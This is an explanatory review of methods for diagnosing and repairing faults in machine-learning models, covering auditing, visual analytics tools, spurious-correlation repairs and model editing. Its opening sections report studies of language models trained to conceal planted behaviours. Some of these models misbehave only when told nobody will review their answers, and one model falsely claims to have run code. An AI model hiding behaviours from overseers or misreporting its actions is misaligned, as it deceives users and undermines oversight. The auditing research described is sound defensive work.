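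Natural faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. Implanting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, so Casper and colleagues think finding one may be much easier than real debugging. They also chose triggers that most people would recognise. In language models, the narrow training used to plant a fault leaves traces in a small part of the activations, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. Some of the best tools in AuditBench probably worked because they made the model repeat content from this training. For example, when the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers had to write a user's message, it often invented a user from Anthropic. A natural tendency learned from millions of ordinary documents may not show up in the model's output this way.

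Planted behaviours may be harder to diagnose in one respect, because the AuditBench team trained the models to conceal them. A model that invents sources by accident has not been trained to hide it.

AuditBench gives the strongest reason for caution. The same behaviours were easy or hard to find depending on how the team had planted them, and tools that helped in one case did harm in another. If a result doesn't carry over from one kind of planting to another, a developer can't assume that it carries over to a fault that nobody planted. A tool's failure is more informative than a success, at least when the planted fault is simple and strong, because an attribution method that can't locate a patch in an image is unlikely to do better with a subtler fault.

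The best way to find out is to test one method on both kinds of fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do this with a method that looks at how quickly a model learns. They train the model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction *p* of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need less change to show it everywhere. The measure is

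*R*(*p*) = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1)

where *e*(*p*) is the strength of the behaviour after this training, as rated by another language model, and *e*(1) is its strength when all the trainable weights can change.

The researchers trained five models to misbehave only if the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out obvious safety warnings under that condition. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten standard techniques for provoking the behaviour could not distinguish these models from their controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five cases. The method also separated seven smaller AuditBench models from their base model, using examples that only resembled the planted behaviour. The researchers had selected these seven because they showed their behaviours clearly.

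They then studied natural faults that other researchers had already found. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which can express distress in long conversations, also learned to do so more readily than two models without this tendency.

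This is encouraging evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural faults, but it covers only two natural behaviours. The result also depends on what fraction of the weights can change, because no model learns the behaviour if the fraction is too small and every model does if it is too large. For Gemma, 5% was enough in one comparison, while another required 15% to 25%. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before she can collect examples of it, just as the engineer had to think of the tag before she could test for it with TCAV.

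Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The false alarm rate is especially hard to measure for natural faults. For example, the evidence that Qwen doesn't recommend hard drugs is a large search that found no prompt that makes it do so. If the method had flagged this behaviour, nobody could have said for certain whether it was a false alarm or a fault the search missed.

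## explAIner, a diagnosis tool with a refinement step

Spinner and colleagues criticise other tools for stopping at diagnosis, and in the same paper they present explAIner, which has a refinement step. They thought the gap between research on explanations and everyday practice existed partly because most explanation tools were standalone prototypes, separate from the software in which developers train and debug models. They therefore built explAIner as an extension of TensorBoard, a widely used dashboard for inspecting models made with the TensorFlow library.

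### Four views in TensorBoard

explAIner adds one view for each stage of the work:

- The understanding view draws the model as a graph of its operations. The user can hover over a node for a short description or click on it for an article about that type of component.
- The diagnosis view is a toolbox of explainers. Some, such as LIME, need the whole model and one input. Others examine a single node of the graph, for instance by plotting how its values changed during training. A card next to each result describes how the method works and how to interpret it.
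- The refinement view lists recommended changes to the model.
- The reporting view lets the user arrange findings from the other views into a summary.

A bar that stays visible in all four views stores the findings, so the user can compare results from before and after a change.

The recommendations are short texts that summarise how a proposed change works and why it might help. A change may aim to make the model more accurate, smaller or faster. The tool uses rules of thumb to select recommendations based on the model's architecture, the task the user seems to be working on and the findings from earlier steps. The user can go to the recommendations from an explainer's result or browse them all.

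explAIner doesn't carry out any of these changes. The developer has to rewrite the model in Python and train it again. A written recommendation is therefore not a transition function in the sense of their framework. It is more useful than a picture alone, because it connects a finding to something the developer could do. But the developer still has to decide whether the advice fits the fault and how exactly to follow it.

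The framework describes more than the software can do. In the invented example of the driving model that fails when birds are visible, the researcher gets several proposed changes from the framework, compares the resulting models and reaches 99.99% accuracy. Spinner and colleagues explain that the software can't do this because developers build models in TensorFlow but analyse them in TensorBoard, and a system combining the two would need a more specialised design.

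### The misread seven

The paper gives one example of a full cycle from diagnosis to refinement, in which a network misclassifies a handwritten seven:

1. The user applies two attribution methods to the image, a saliency map and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. The refinement view recommends convolutional layers.
3. The developer changes the network accordingly.
4. The user applies both methods again. The network now recognises the seven, and the caption describes the new maps as showing "a correct focus on the relevant features".

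The saliency map uses the gradient. LRP starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. In its basic form, neuron *i* receives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j* in the next layer, *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two pixels contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, the pixels receive 0.6 and 0.2.

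The advice was sensible because each neuron in a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so the network has to learn to recognise the bar of a seven separately at each position. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so the network can recognise a pattern it learned in one place when it appears in another.

The diagnosis, however, probably didn't contribute much to the advice. A rule that recommends convolutional layers for any image classifier without them would have produced the same recommendation whichever digit was misread, or even if none was. The paper doesn't explain how the two maps led to this recommendation and not another.

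The correct prediction afterwards is also weak evidence of a repair. Suppose the old network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 test images and the new one misclassifies 100. The new network must then correct at least 100 of the old errors, so a misread seven picked at random from those errors would probably have a good chance of being corrected, whatever caused it. The paper doesn't report results for other sevens or accuracy before and after the change. Retraining the old architecture a few times from different random weights would also help, since the original network might have only just got this seven wrong.

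The improved maps add little to this. In many networks, the basic form of LRP gives the same map as gradient × input, which can show a digit regardless of what the network has learned.

Spinner and colleagues also count a new architecture as a different model, so by their definition, adding convolutional layers in the example doesn't refine the original network. The developer has trained a second network that doesn't make this particular mistake. That may be good engineering, but it doesn't show which part of the first network was at fault.

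### Nine users and a set of digits

Spinner and colleagues tested explAIner with nine people. Two were novices who had never built a neural network, two were doctoral students who analysed linguistic data but had no experience with deep learning, and five were developers who knew TensorFlow and TensorBoard. In sessions of about an hour, each participant worked with a member of the team on a simple and a more complex network, both trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Participants thought aloud as they worked through understanding, diagnosis and refinement, and the team interviewed them before and after the session.

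All nine participants found the system useful overall, though about half thought it too complex for beginners. Many would have preferred to combine understanding and diagnosis in one step. The developers valued the diagnosis view more than the others did.

Some participants didn't trust the explainers' results. This was more of a problem for developers and novices than for the doctoral students with linguistic data. Spinner and colleagues had added descriptions and links to build confidence, and they suggest explaining the explanations further, for example by showing the simple model that LIME fits. This would help users understand a method, but it can't establish that the method is right about a particular network.

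Participants had mixed opinions on refinement. Some were enthusiastic and asked for more, such as code snippets or building blocks for assembling a model. Others doubted that a user could refine a model with a click. They agreed that this would be valuable but didn't believe a tool could do it well enough. Participants often rated refinement as the step with the most potential and the hardest to build. Several wanted to compare models side by side and see the effect of a proposed change before committing to it, which would have addressed the main weakness of the seven example.

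The study aimed to find where explAIner needed improvement, and it did that well. It wasn't designed to show that people produce better models with the tool. Spinner and colleagues don't report whether any participant corrected a network, and nobody worked without the tool for comparison. The study also used MNIST digits, which the team behind another visual analytics tool, CNNVis, had found too simple to give much insight into diagnosis and refinement, according to Subramonyam and Hullman.

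### Removing idle filters with DeepEyes

Spinner and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier tools went beyond diagnosis. For single models, they list CNNVis, RetainVis (for networks that process medical records) and DeepEyes.

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents CNNVis as a tool for understanding, diagnosing and refining image classifiers. Subramonyam and Hullman report that an expert in that study added batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, and that the error fell by 9% after retraining. This figure covers all errors rather than a specific fault.

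*DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest counterexample to the 2019 claim. Choo and Liu call it an initial effort towards refinement because users can remove filters that are hardly ever active. A filter is the pattern detector behind one feature map. *DeepEyes* was designed to help developers choose the number of layers and filters. Developers usually do this by trial and error, and each attempt can take days because they have to retrain the network.

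DeepEyes therefore analyses a network while it is still training. The user begins by looking for layers that have stopped changing. For each sampled patch of an image, DeepEyes divides the filters' activations by their sum to get proportions *p*ᵢ, and computes

perplexity = 2^(−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ)

The perplexity is roughly the number of filters that respond to a patch. If a layer has four filters with activations 6, 0, 0 and 0, the perplexity is 1. With 3, 3, 0 and 0 it is 2, and with four equal activations it is 4. A histogram shows the perplexity for many patches. The layer is still learning while the histogram keeps shifting. Once the histogram settles, the user can examine the layer in detail.

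One display shows each filter's highest activation so far, which reveals "dead" filters that respond to nothing. It can also show how often each filter is active, since a filter that responds to every patch is just as uninformative. Another display places filters close together if they respond to the same patches. The similarity of filters *i* and *j* is

φᵢⱼ = Σ min(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) / Σ max(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ)

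where *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ are their activations for the same patch and the sums cover all sampled patches. If one filter has the activations 3, 0 and 1 on three patches and the other has 2, 0 and 2, the similarity is (2 + 0 + 1) / (3 + 0 + 2) = 0.6. Many near-duplicates suggest that the layer is too large.

The team first applied DeepEyes to a standard network for MNIST digits. Of the 20 filters in the first layer, 10 had very low activations after 100 training steps, and several of the others responded to every patch. A later layer with 500 filters also had dead and duplicate filters. The team reduced these layers to 10 and 100 filters. After 2,000 training steps, the old and new networks both had 98.2% accuracy.

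The second network detected dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. Pathologists count these cells to judge how aggressive a tumour is. A scatterplot showed that the two classes were already well separated in the data entering the first fully connected layer. The team removed this layer and retrained the network, and test accuracy again stayed the same, at 95.9%. They then contacted the network's developers, who had already reached the same conclusions after several blind modifications. This confirmation from outside the project is better support than most case studies have. It also shows that trial and error could find the answer. DeepEyes may have found it faster, but nobody measured the time.

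These changes made the networks smaller and faster but corrected no errors. They count as repairs only if an idle filter is a fault. If it is, the diagnosis leads almost directly to the change, because a filter that contributes nothing can be removed. An attribution map for a misread digit doesn't show what to change. But the evaluation of the smaller networks leaves some doubt. The team trained the smaller digit network for comparison with the original, so the number of filters mattered, not which ones were dead. Testing whether 10 was a good choice would also require trying 5 or 15. For the tumour network, equal accuracy could conceal a shift from false alarms to missed cells, and the paper doesn't report the two separately.

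Pezzotti and colleagues also studied a network that made many errors. Developers had trained it to recognise objects and then retrained it to recognise 20 styles of image, such as "Romantic" or "Vintage", with an accuracy of 34.5%. Using DeepEyes, the team saw that the filters in the fifth layer barely responded to images labelled "Geometric Composition", probably because the original training data had contained nothing similar. They also found a filter for human faces, which was of little use because faces appear in many styles. They concluded that this layer needed to learn new patterns. This plausibly explains the network's mistakes, but the paper doesn't report a changed network or a new accuracy. It reports measured changes only for the two cases in which the team was looking for waste.

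### How researchers evaluate visual tools

The evaluations of explAIner and DeepEyes are fairly typical. For their 2023 review, Subramonyam and Hullman started with the 259 papers that Yuan and colleagues had collected and added 155 from a search covering 2020 to 2022. They kept the 76 papers that presented an interactive visualization, stated its design goals, explained how it could lead to changes in a model and included some evaluation. They selected 52 of these for close reading.

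Both researchers coded the same five papers to develop their categories, then divided the 52 between them and spent two to three hours on each. They recorded every insight a paper described, the knowledge a user would need to reach it and any action that followed. They distinguished actions people had taken from actions people could take. Most papers had only one coder, so the counts depend partly on individual judgment, although the researchers discussed the results.

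| What the paper contains | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A change that somebody made | 27 |
| A change that an expert user made | 15 |
| Only suggestions for possible changes | 15 |
| Neither changes nor suggestions | 10 |
| A description or measurement of a change's effect | 19 |
| A case study of how someone might use the tool | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| A measurement of users' performance | 8 |

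The last three rows help explain why so few papers measured an effect. Every paper had a case study, in which an expert or an imagined user makes observations with the tool. A case study usually counts as a success if the observations seem valuable, and the judges are often experts who helped design the tool. In three papers, the authors served as the experts in the preliminary studies.

Subramonyam and Hullman compare such a case study to an existence proof. The case study shows that the tool can help at least once, but not that it helps on average. Researchers who know a data set well may also build a tool that is especially good at revealing what they already know. Most papers present one to three successful cases and omit how many attempts it took to find them.

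This practice can reasonably be defended because designing a new way to display a network is exploratory work, and a few experts can give useful feedback long before a controlled experiment would make sense. Subramonyam and Hullman accept this, but they object to papers that go on to claim that human knowledge improves models in general. They ask researchers to report a model's performance before and after each change, along with the failures and confusion they observed among users.

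Their own sample isn't a complete survey of the field, and since it ends in 2022, it doesn't cover tools for recent language models. But the 2026 evaluation of VeriLLMed relied on interviews and two case studies, which suggests that evaluation habits haven't changed much.

### What data scientists notice

A tool can lead to a good change only if its users notice the fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who had not designed the tools would notice faults. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, built these problems into a task and watched 11 others attempt it.

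The task was to examine a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000, based on US census data from 1994. Each participant used one of two publicly available tools. Six had a generalised additive model, or GAM, which gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

*s*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

The tool plots these curves, so the user sees the model itself. The other five used SHAP, which explains a more complex model by dividing the credit for a prediction among the features. Suppose a model's score is 0.2 with no information about a person, 0.5 with only their age, 0.4 with only their education and 0.9 with both. Age adds 0.3 if it is included before education and 0.5 if it is included after, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.4. Education gets 0.3 by the same method, and the two add up to the total increase of 0.7.

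| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two features | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours divided into four uneven groups | 3 |
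| Too few examples | A request to improve the model based on 20 errors | 8 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Two of the three problems noticed most often were ones that someone could recognise by thinking about the question, without reading a chart closely. The scoring was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also directed participants to the affected features, which would not happen in ordinary work.

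The missing values produced a spike at age 38, much as imputed averages produced an odd dip in a curve in the Prospector paper's glucose example. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant took the tool's clear display of the symptom as a justification of the model. Participants were nevertheless confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools simply because they were popular.

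Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. Participants saw prepared charts and could not explore the model themselves. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored the content of the charts. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did, and few in either group expressed suspicions about the data or the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model highly for deployment, often because of its performance figures or their own intuition. Participants who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding.

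Other studies are more encouraging. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten practitioners who used a different explanation tool in a practical task. Most answered questions with it successfully, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each class is before one looks at the features. The paper recommends good tutorials even for experienced users. Tutorials may not be enough, however, since Kaur and colleagues provided one and few of their participants could describe the charts accurately. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a study by Kulesza and colleagues, the developers of EluciDebug, as evidence that people can debug a model better when they accurately understand how it behaves.

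The experiments by Kaur and colleagues had no group that worked without a tool, so they don't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding problems. They also ended before anyone changed the model. To measure how much a tool helps with repair, researchers would have to give two groups of developers the same faulty model and the same amount of time, let only one group use the tool, and test the resulting models on new data. Suppose the original model misses 60% of obstacles at night, and the group with the tool reduces this to 20% while the group without it reaches 25%. Researchers who looked only at the first group's model before and after would credit the tool with an improvement of 40 percentage points, when it had contributed only 5.

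## Experiments that try to repair a diagnosed fault

Papers on visual analytics rarely measure how changing a model affects a particular fault. Other machine learning researchers have often measured this, many of them in image classifiers that rely on the background. This fault is easy to recognise and measure, so the experiments show how much work remains after diagnosis.

### Birds on the wrong background

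A common test is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. A classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, the background usually matches the bird.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 1,057 | 56 |
| **Landbird** | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would classify 95% of these images correctly. In the test set, half of the birds of each kind are on the wrong background. Researchers calculate the accuracy for each of the four groups and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. For the carmaker's classifier, the worst group would be blocked roads with birds in the sky, where accuracy was 0% even though overall accuracy was 99.1%.

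The papers also report an average accuracy, but calculate it differently. Some weight each group by its share of the training images, and others count all four groups equally. If a classifier is right about 99% of images with the usual background and 75% of the rest, its average is 97.8% by the first method and 87% by the second.

### Changing the training data

The most direct repair is to remove the misleading pattern from the data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same type of network on four versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on normal images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

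| Training images | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Balancing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9%. The paper gives no average accuracy for this experiment, so we can't tell how the change affected accuracy on ordinary images.

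The last row shows that an obvious repair may do little. A developer who sees an attribution map highlight the background might cut the background out of the training images. This hardly helped, presumably because a network trained without backgrounds does not learn to ignore them.

To balance the data, the repairer has to know that the background is the problem and have images that break the pattern. Researchers can easily make such images for Waterbirds, but the carmaker would have to film them. New data can also introduce a new fault, as the hospital team found when the diagnoses they added leaked the outcome.

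An option that takes less computation is to discard images until the four groups are the same size. Since the smallest group has 56 images, at most 224 of the 4,795 would remain. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method. It requires a background label for every training image.

### Penalising attributions on the background

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) wrote that explanation tools such as LIME "cannot correct the problems they reveal", much the same complaint that Spinner and colleagues made two years later. Ross and colleagues' solution was to make the explanation part of the training.

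A person first marks the features that should not matter. The mask *A*ₙ_d is 1 if feature *d* should be irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. For Waterbirds, it would be 1 for every background pixel. Training then minimises

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( *A*ₙ_d · ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term rewards right answers. *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The term is large if the model gives the correct class a low probability.
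- The second term rewards right reasons. The derivative measures how sensitive the logarithms of the probabilities are to feature *d*. Multiplying by the mask removes the bird's pixels from the sum, so the term is large if the prediction depends on the background.
- The third term is the sum of the squared weights θᵢ, a standard addition that discourages large weights.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

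Suppose a model has one input for the bird and one for the background, and both equal 1 for a waterbird on water. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. Here are two possible models, with λ₁ = 0.1.

| | Bird weight 0.2, background weight 2 | Bird weight 2, background weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "waterbird" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
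| Right answers | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Right reasons, times λ₁ | 0.256 | 0.003 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4.04 | 4.04 |

The label can't distinguish the two models on this image, but the second term favours the one that relies on the bird.

Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values on held-out data. That doesn't work if the held-out data contain the same misleading pattern, because the model that exploits the pattern will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. If λ₁ is far too high, the model does no better than guessing.

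One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and only 55% on the test images. With a mask over the patches, test accuracy was about the same as the 96% the network reached on digits without patches.

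Faults are harder to repair in models that classify photographs. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) applied the penalty to a Waterbirds classifier, using an exact outline of every bird. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 72.1% to 82.3%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 28.4% to 54.0%, so the classifier still got almost half of that group wrong. Further training without the penalty did not help, so the improvement came from the penalty.

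Lee and colleagues also developed a method that needs no outlines. They showed people the classifier's attribution maps and asked, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" They trained the classifier to preserve the maps people approved and change the ones people rejected. Worst-group accuracy rose to 72.3% and average accuracy to 85.2%. With answers for only 500 of the 4,795 training images, worst-group accuracy still reached 69.7%.

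This is good evidence that a visual diagnosis can contribute to a repair, because people's judgments of the maps directly determined the change. The approved maps, which showed where the classifier should look, helped more than the rejected maps, which showed where it had looked by mistake. The classifier reached 67.4% with the approved maps alone and 46.6% with the rejected maps alone.

### Retraining only the last layer

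Once the background was replaced with grey, every network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on biased images could correctly classify at least 93% of the worst group. This suggests that the networks had learned to recognise birds and that the fault was in their last layer, which gave too much weight to the background.

If this is right, most of the network needs no repair. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore proceeded as follows:

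1. Train a network on the biased images in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take equally many images from each of the four groups in a separate, smaller data set.
4. Train a new last layer on these images.

They repeated the last two steps ten times with different random selections and averaged the weights. For the road classifier, the same procedure would recalculate the weights 0.9 and −0.5 from frames in which birds are equally common over clear and blocked roads, and would leave the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ unchanged.

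Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The background helps classify most of the images in that average, so a network that ignores it gets some wrong that it would otherwise get right. The average also fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points on the study's three other data sets.

| Repair | Worst group | Average | What the repairer needs |
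|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 73.8% → 91.9% | Not reported | New images that break the pattern |
| Attribution penalty | 28.4% → 54.0% | 72.1% → 82.3% (groups count equally) | An outline of the bird in each training image |
| New last layer | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% (weighted by group size) | Bird and background labels for a smaller set of images |

The penalty results come from Lee and colleagues, who started with a much weaker classifier, so the table doesn't show that the penalty is the worst method. All three repairs require someone to know beforehand which part of the image is misleading or which part matters.

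Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the network had to recognise the vehicle. When the digit always predicted the label, retraining the last layer could not fully make up for what the earlier layers had missed.

The method was also less successful at making a photograph classifier rely more on shape than on texture. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, the original classifier followed the shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34.0%, and complete retraining raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with complete retraining.

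### Repairs with less information

Researchers often test repairs with more information than a developer would have. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods under harder conditions. They used few images and a very strong misleading pattern, and the data used to choose the settings had the same bias as the training data.

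The first of the five methods is last-layer retraining. The second, Group DRO, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The third and fourth both find the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the unwanted feature. The third removes this direction from the activations, and the fourth penalises the network for depending on it, much as Ross and colleagues penalised dependence on individual pixels. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates images altered to change the classifier's prediction and adds them to the training data.

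The methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. This supports the idea that explanations can help with repair. However, Bender also led the 2023 work that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation, so an outside replication would be useful.

Every method except the best-performing one needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them automatically by clustering attribution maps, so that images the classifier processed in similar ways would be grouped together. This worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Small groups also made it hard to choose the right settings, because in a group with only five validation images, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 20 percentage points.

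Other recent results also show the cost of missing or wrong information:

- *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a repair that needs no background labels and no retraining. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with labels and a larger network.
- *Inference Dynamics* (2026) deliberately damaged the background masks that its repair depends on. Worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with accurate masks. It fell to 80.9% when the masks were much too large, and to 70.7% when large parts of the background were missing from them.
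- *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested repairs on car images with several misleading patterns. Every method that relied on a language model to name the unwanted feature did worse than no repair at all. A confident but incomplete diagnosis can therefore do harm.

### When the fault returns in another form

A network that can no longer use one misleading pattern may rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second misleading pattern. Repairing only the network's reliance on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy in the group used to test for reliance on the watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, which suggests that this reliance had increased. Repairing the network's reliance on both patterns raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A developer who knew only about the background would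 have seen a large improvement and might have stopped there.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) penalises a network for using the direction in its activations that represents the background. This direction can change during training, and the network's reliance on the background then grows again. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps tracked these changes, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95%. With longer intervals, the reliance grew back more strongly.

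### Locating a fact in a language model

Last-layer retraining worked partly because Kirichenko and colleagues had found where in the network the fault was. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same approach works for a false fact in a language model, by finding the layer that stores the fact and changing the weights there. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

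They located facts with causal tracing, a method by Meng and colleagues. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model and store its activations for every word at every layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but put the stored activations back for one word at one layer and its closest neighbours.
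4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The result is the tracing effect:

effect = (*p*_restored − *p*_noisy) / (*p*_original − *p*_noisy)

If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5, so restoring these activations recovers half of the lost probability. Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time. They studied only the MLP blocks, which process each word separately and which earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. For each layer, they recorded the largest effect for any word.

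Editing methods at the time changed layers within the range 4 to 9. When 652 facts that GPT-J knew were traced, many seemed to be located elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### Editing the same fact at different layers

To change a fact, Hase and colleagues used ROME, a method that calculates a small change to one weight matrix in one layer. They made the model learn something false, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The experiment therefore measures how easily one can replace a stored fact, not how well one can correct a real error, though a correction would use the same procedure. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

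rewrite score = (*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

If the probability of "Sweden" rises from 0.02 to 0.902, the score is 0.882/0.98 = 0.9. There is also a paraphrase score, which measures whether the edit still works when the prompt is reworded, and a neighbourhood score, which measures whether similar facts stay the same. After an edit about Paris, for example, the model should give the same answers about Marseille as before.

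Hase and colleagues edited the facts at nine layers. If editing a fact where it is stored helps, edits should score higher at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

They also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains.

| Factor | Variation explained |
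|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Some layers are better to edit than others, and the same layers are better for nearly all facts. Once we know which layer someone edited, knowing the tracing effect barely helps us predict whether the edit worked.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so it may not be a fair test, because there was little variation left to explain. They therefore tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for the tracing effect to explain, but including it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

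The relationship was strongest in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit has to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly. Even in that task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing. The main result also held for a second language model, for a second set of facts, and on the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

### Why the best place to edit can be elsewhere

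Each layer of a language model adds something to a running total, which later layers use as input. Suppose a model has three layers and answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. Layers 1 and 3 add 0, and layer 2 adds 3. Causal tracing would correctly point to layer 2. But editing either layer 1 or layer 3 to add −5 would bring the total to −2, and the model would answer "Paris" even though layer 2 still contains the old fact.

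Causal tracing finds layers where restoring information is enough to bring back an answer, whereas editing only requires a layer where new information is enough to override one, and many layers can meet that requirement. Hase and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't consider it complete. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a model, so it is surprising that an edit can work at so many layers.

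Researchers often support a claim that a behaviour is located in a particular part of a model by changing that part and showing that the behaviour changes, as Transluce did when it temporarily suppressed neurons. Such a test doesn't show that the part is the only or best place to change the behaviour.

An edit that overrides a fact may also be less reliable than one that removes it, because the old answer can return if a differently worded question doesn't activate the edit.

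### Later results on model editing

Causal tracing may also be too imprecise to choose a single layer to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts, which led to layers 16, 12 and 20. The results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, so they were not random, but someone who had to pick one layer would choose a different one depending on the prompt.

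*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a much closer relationship between tracing effects and editing success, but only in one of two models. The models, LLaDA and Dream, generate text by filling in hidden words instead of always writing the next one. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits also worked well at many layers with weak effects. These figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact. The study still recommends testing edits at different layers instead of relying on the trace.

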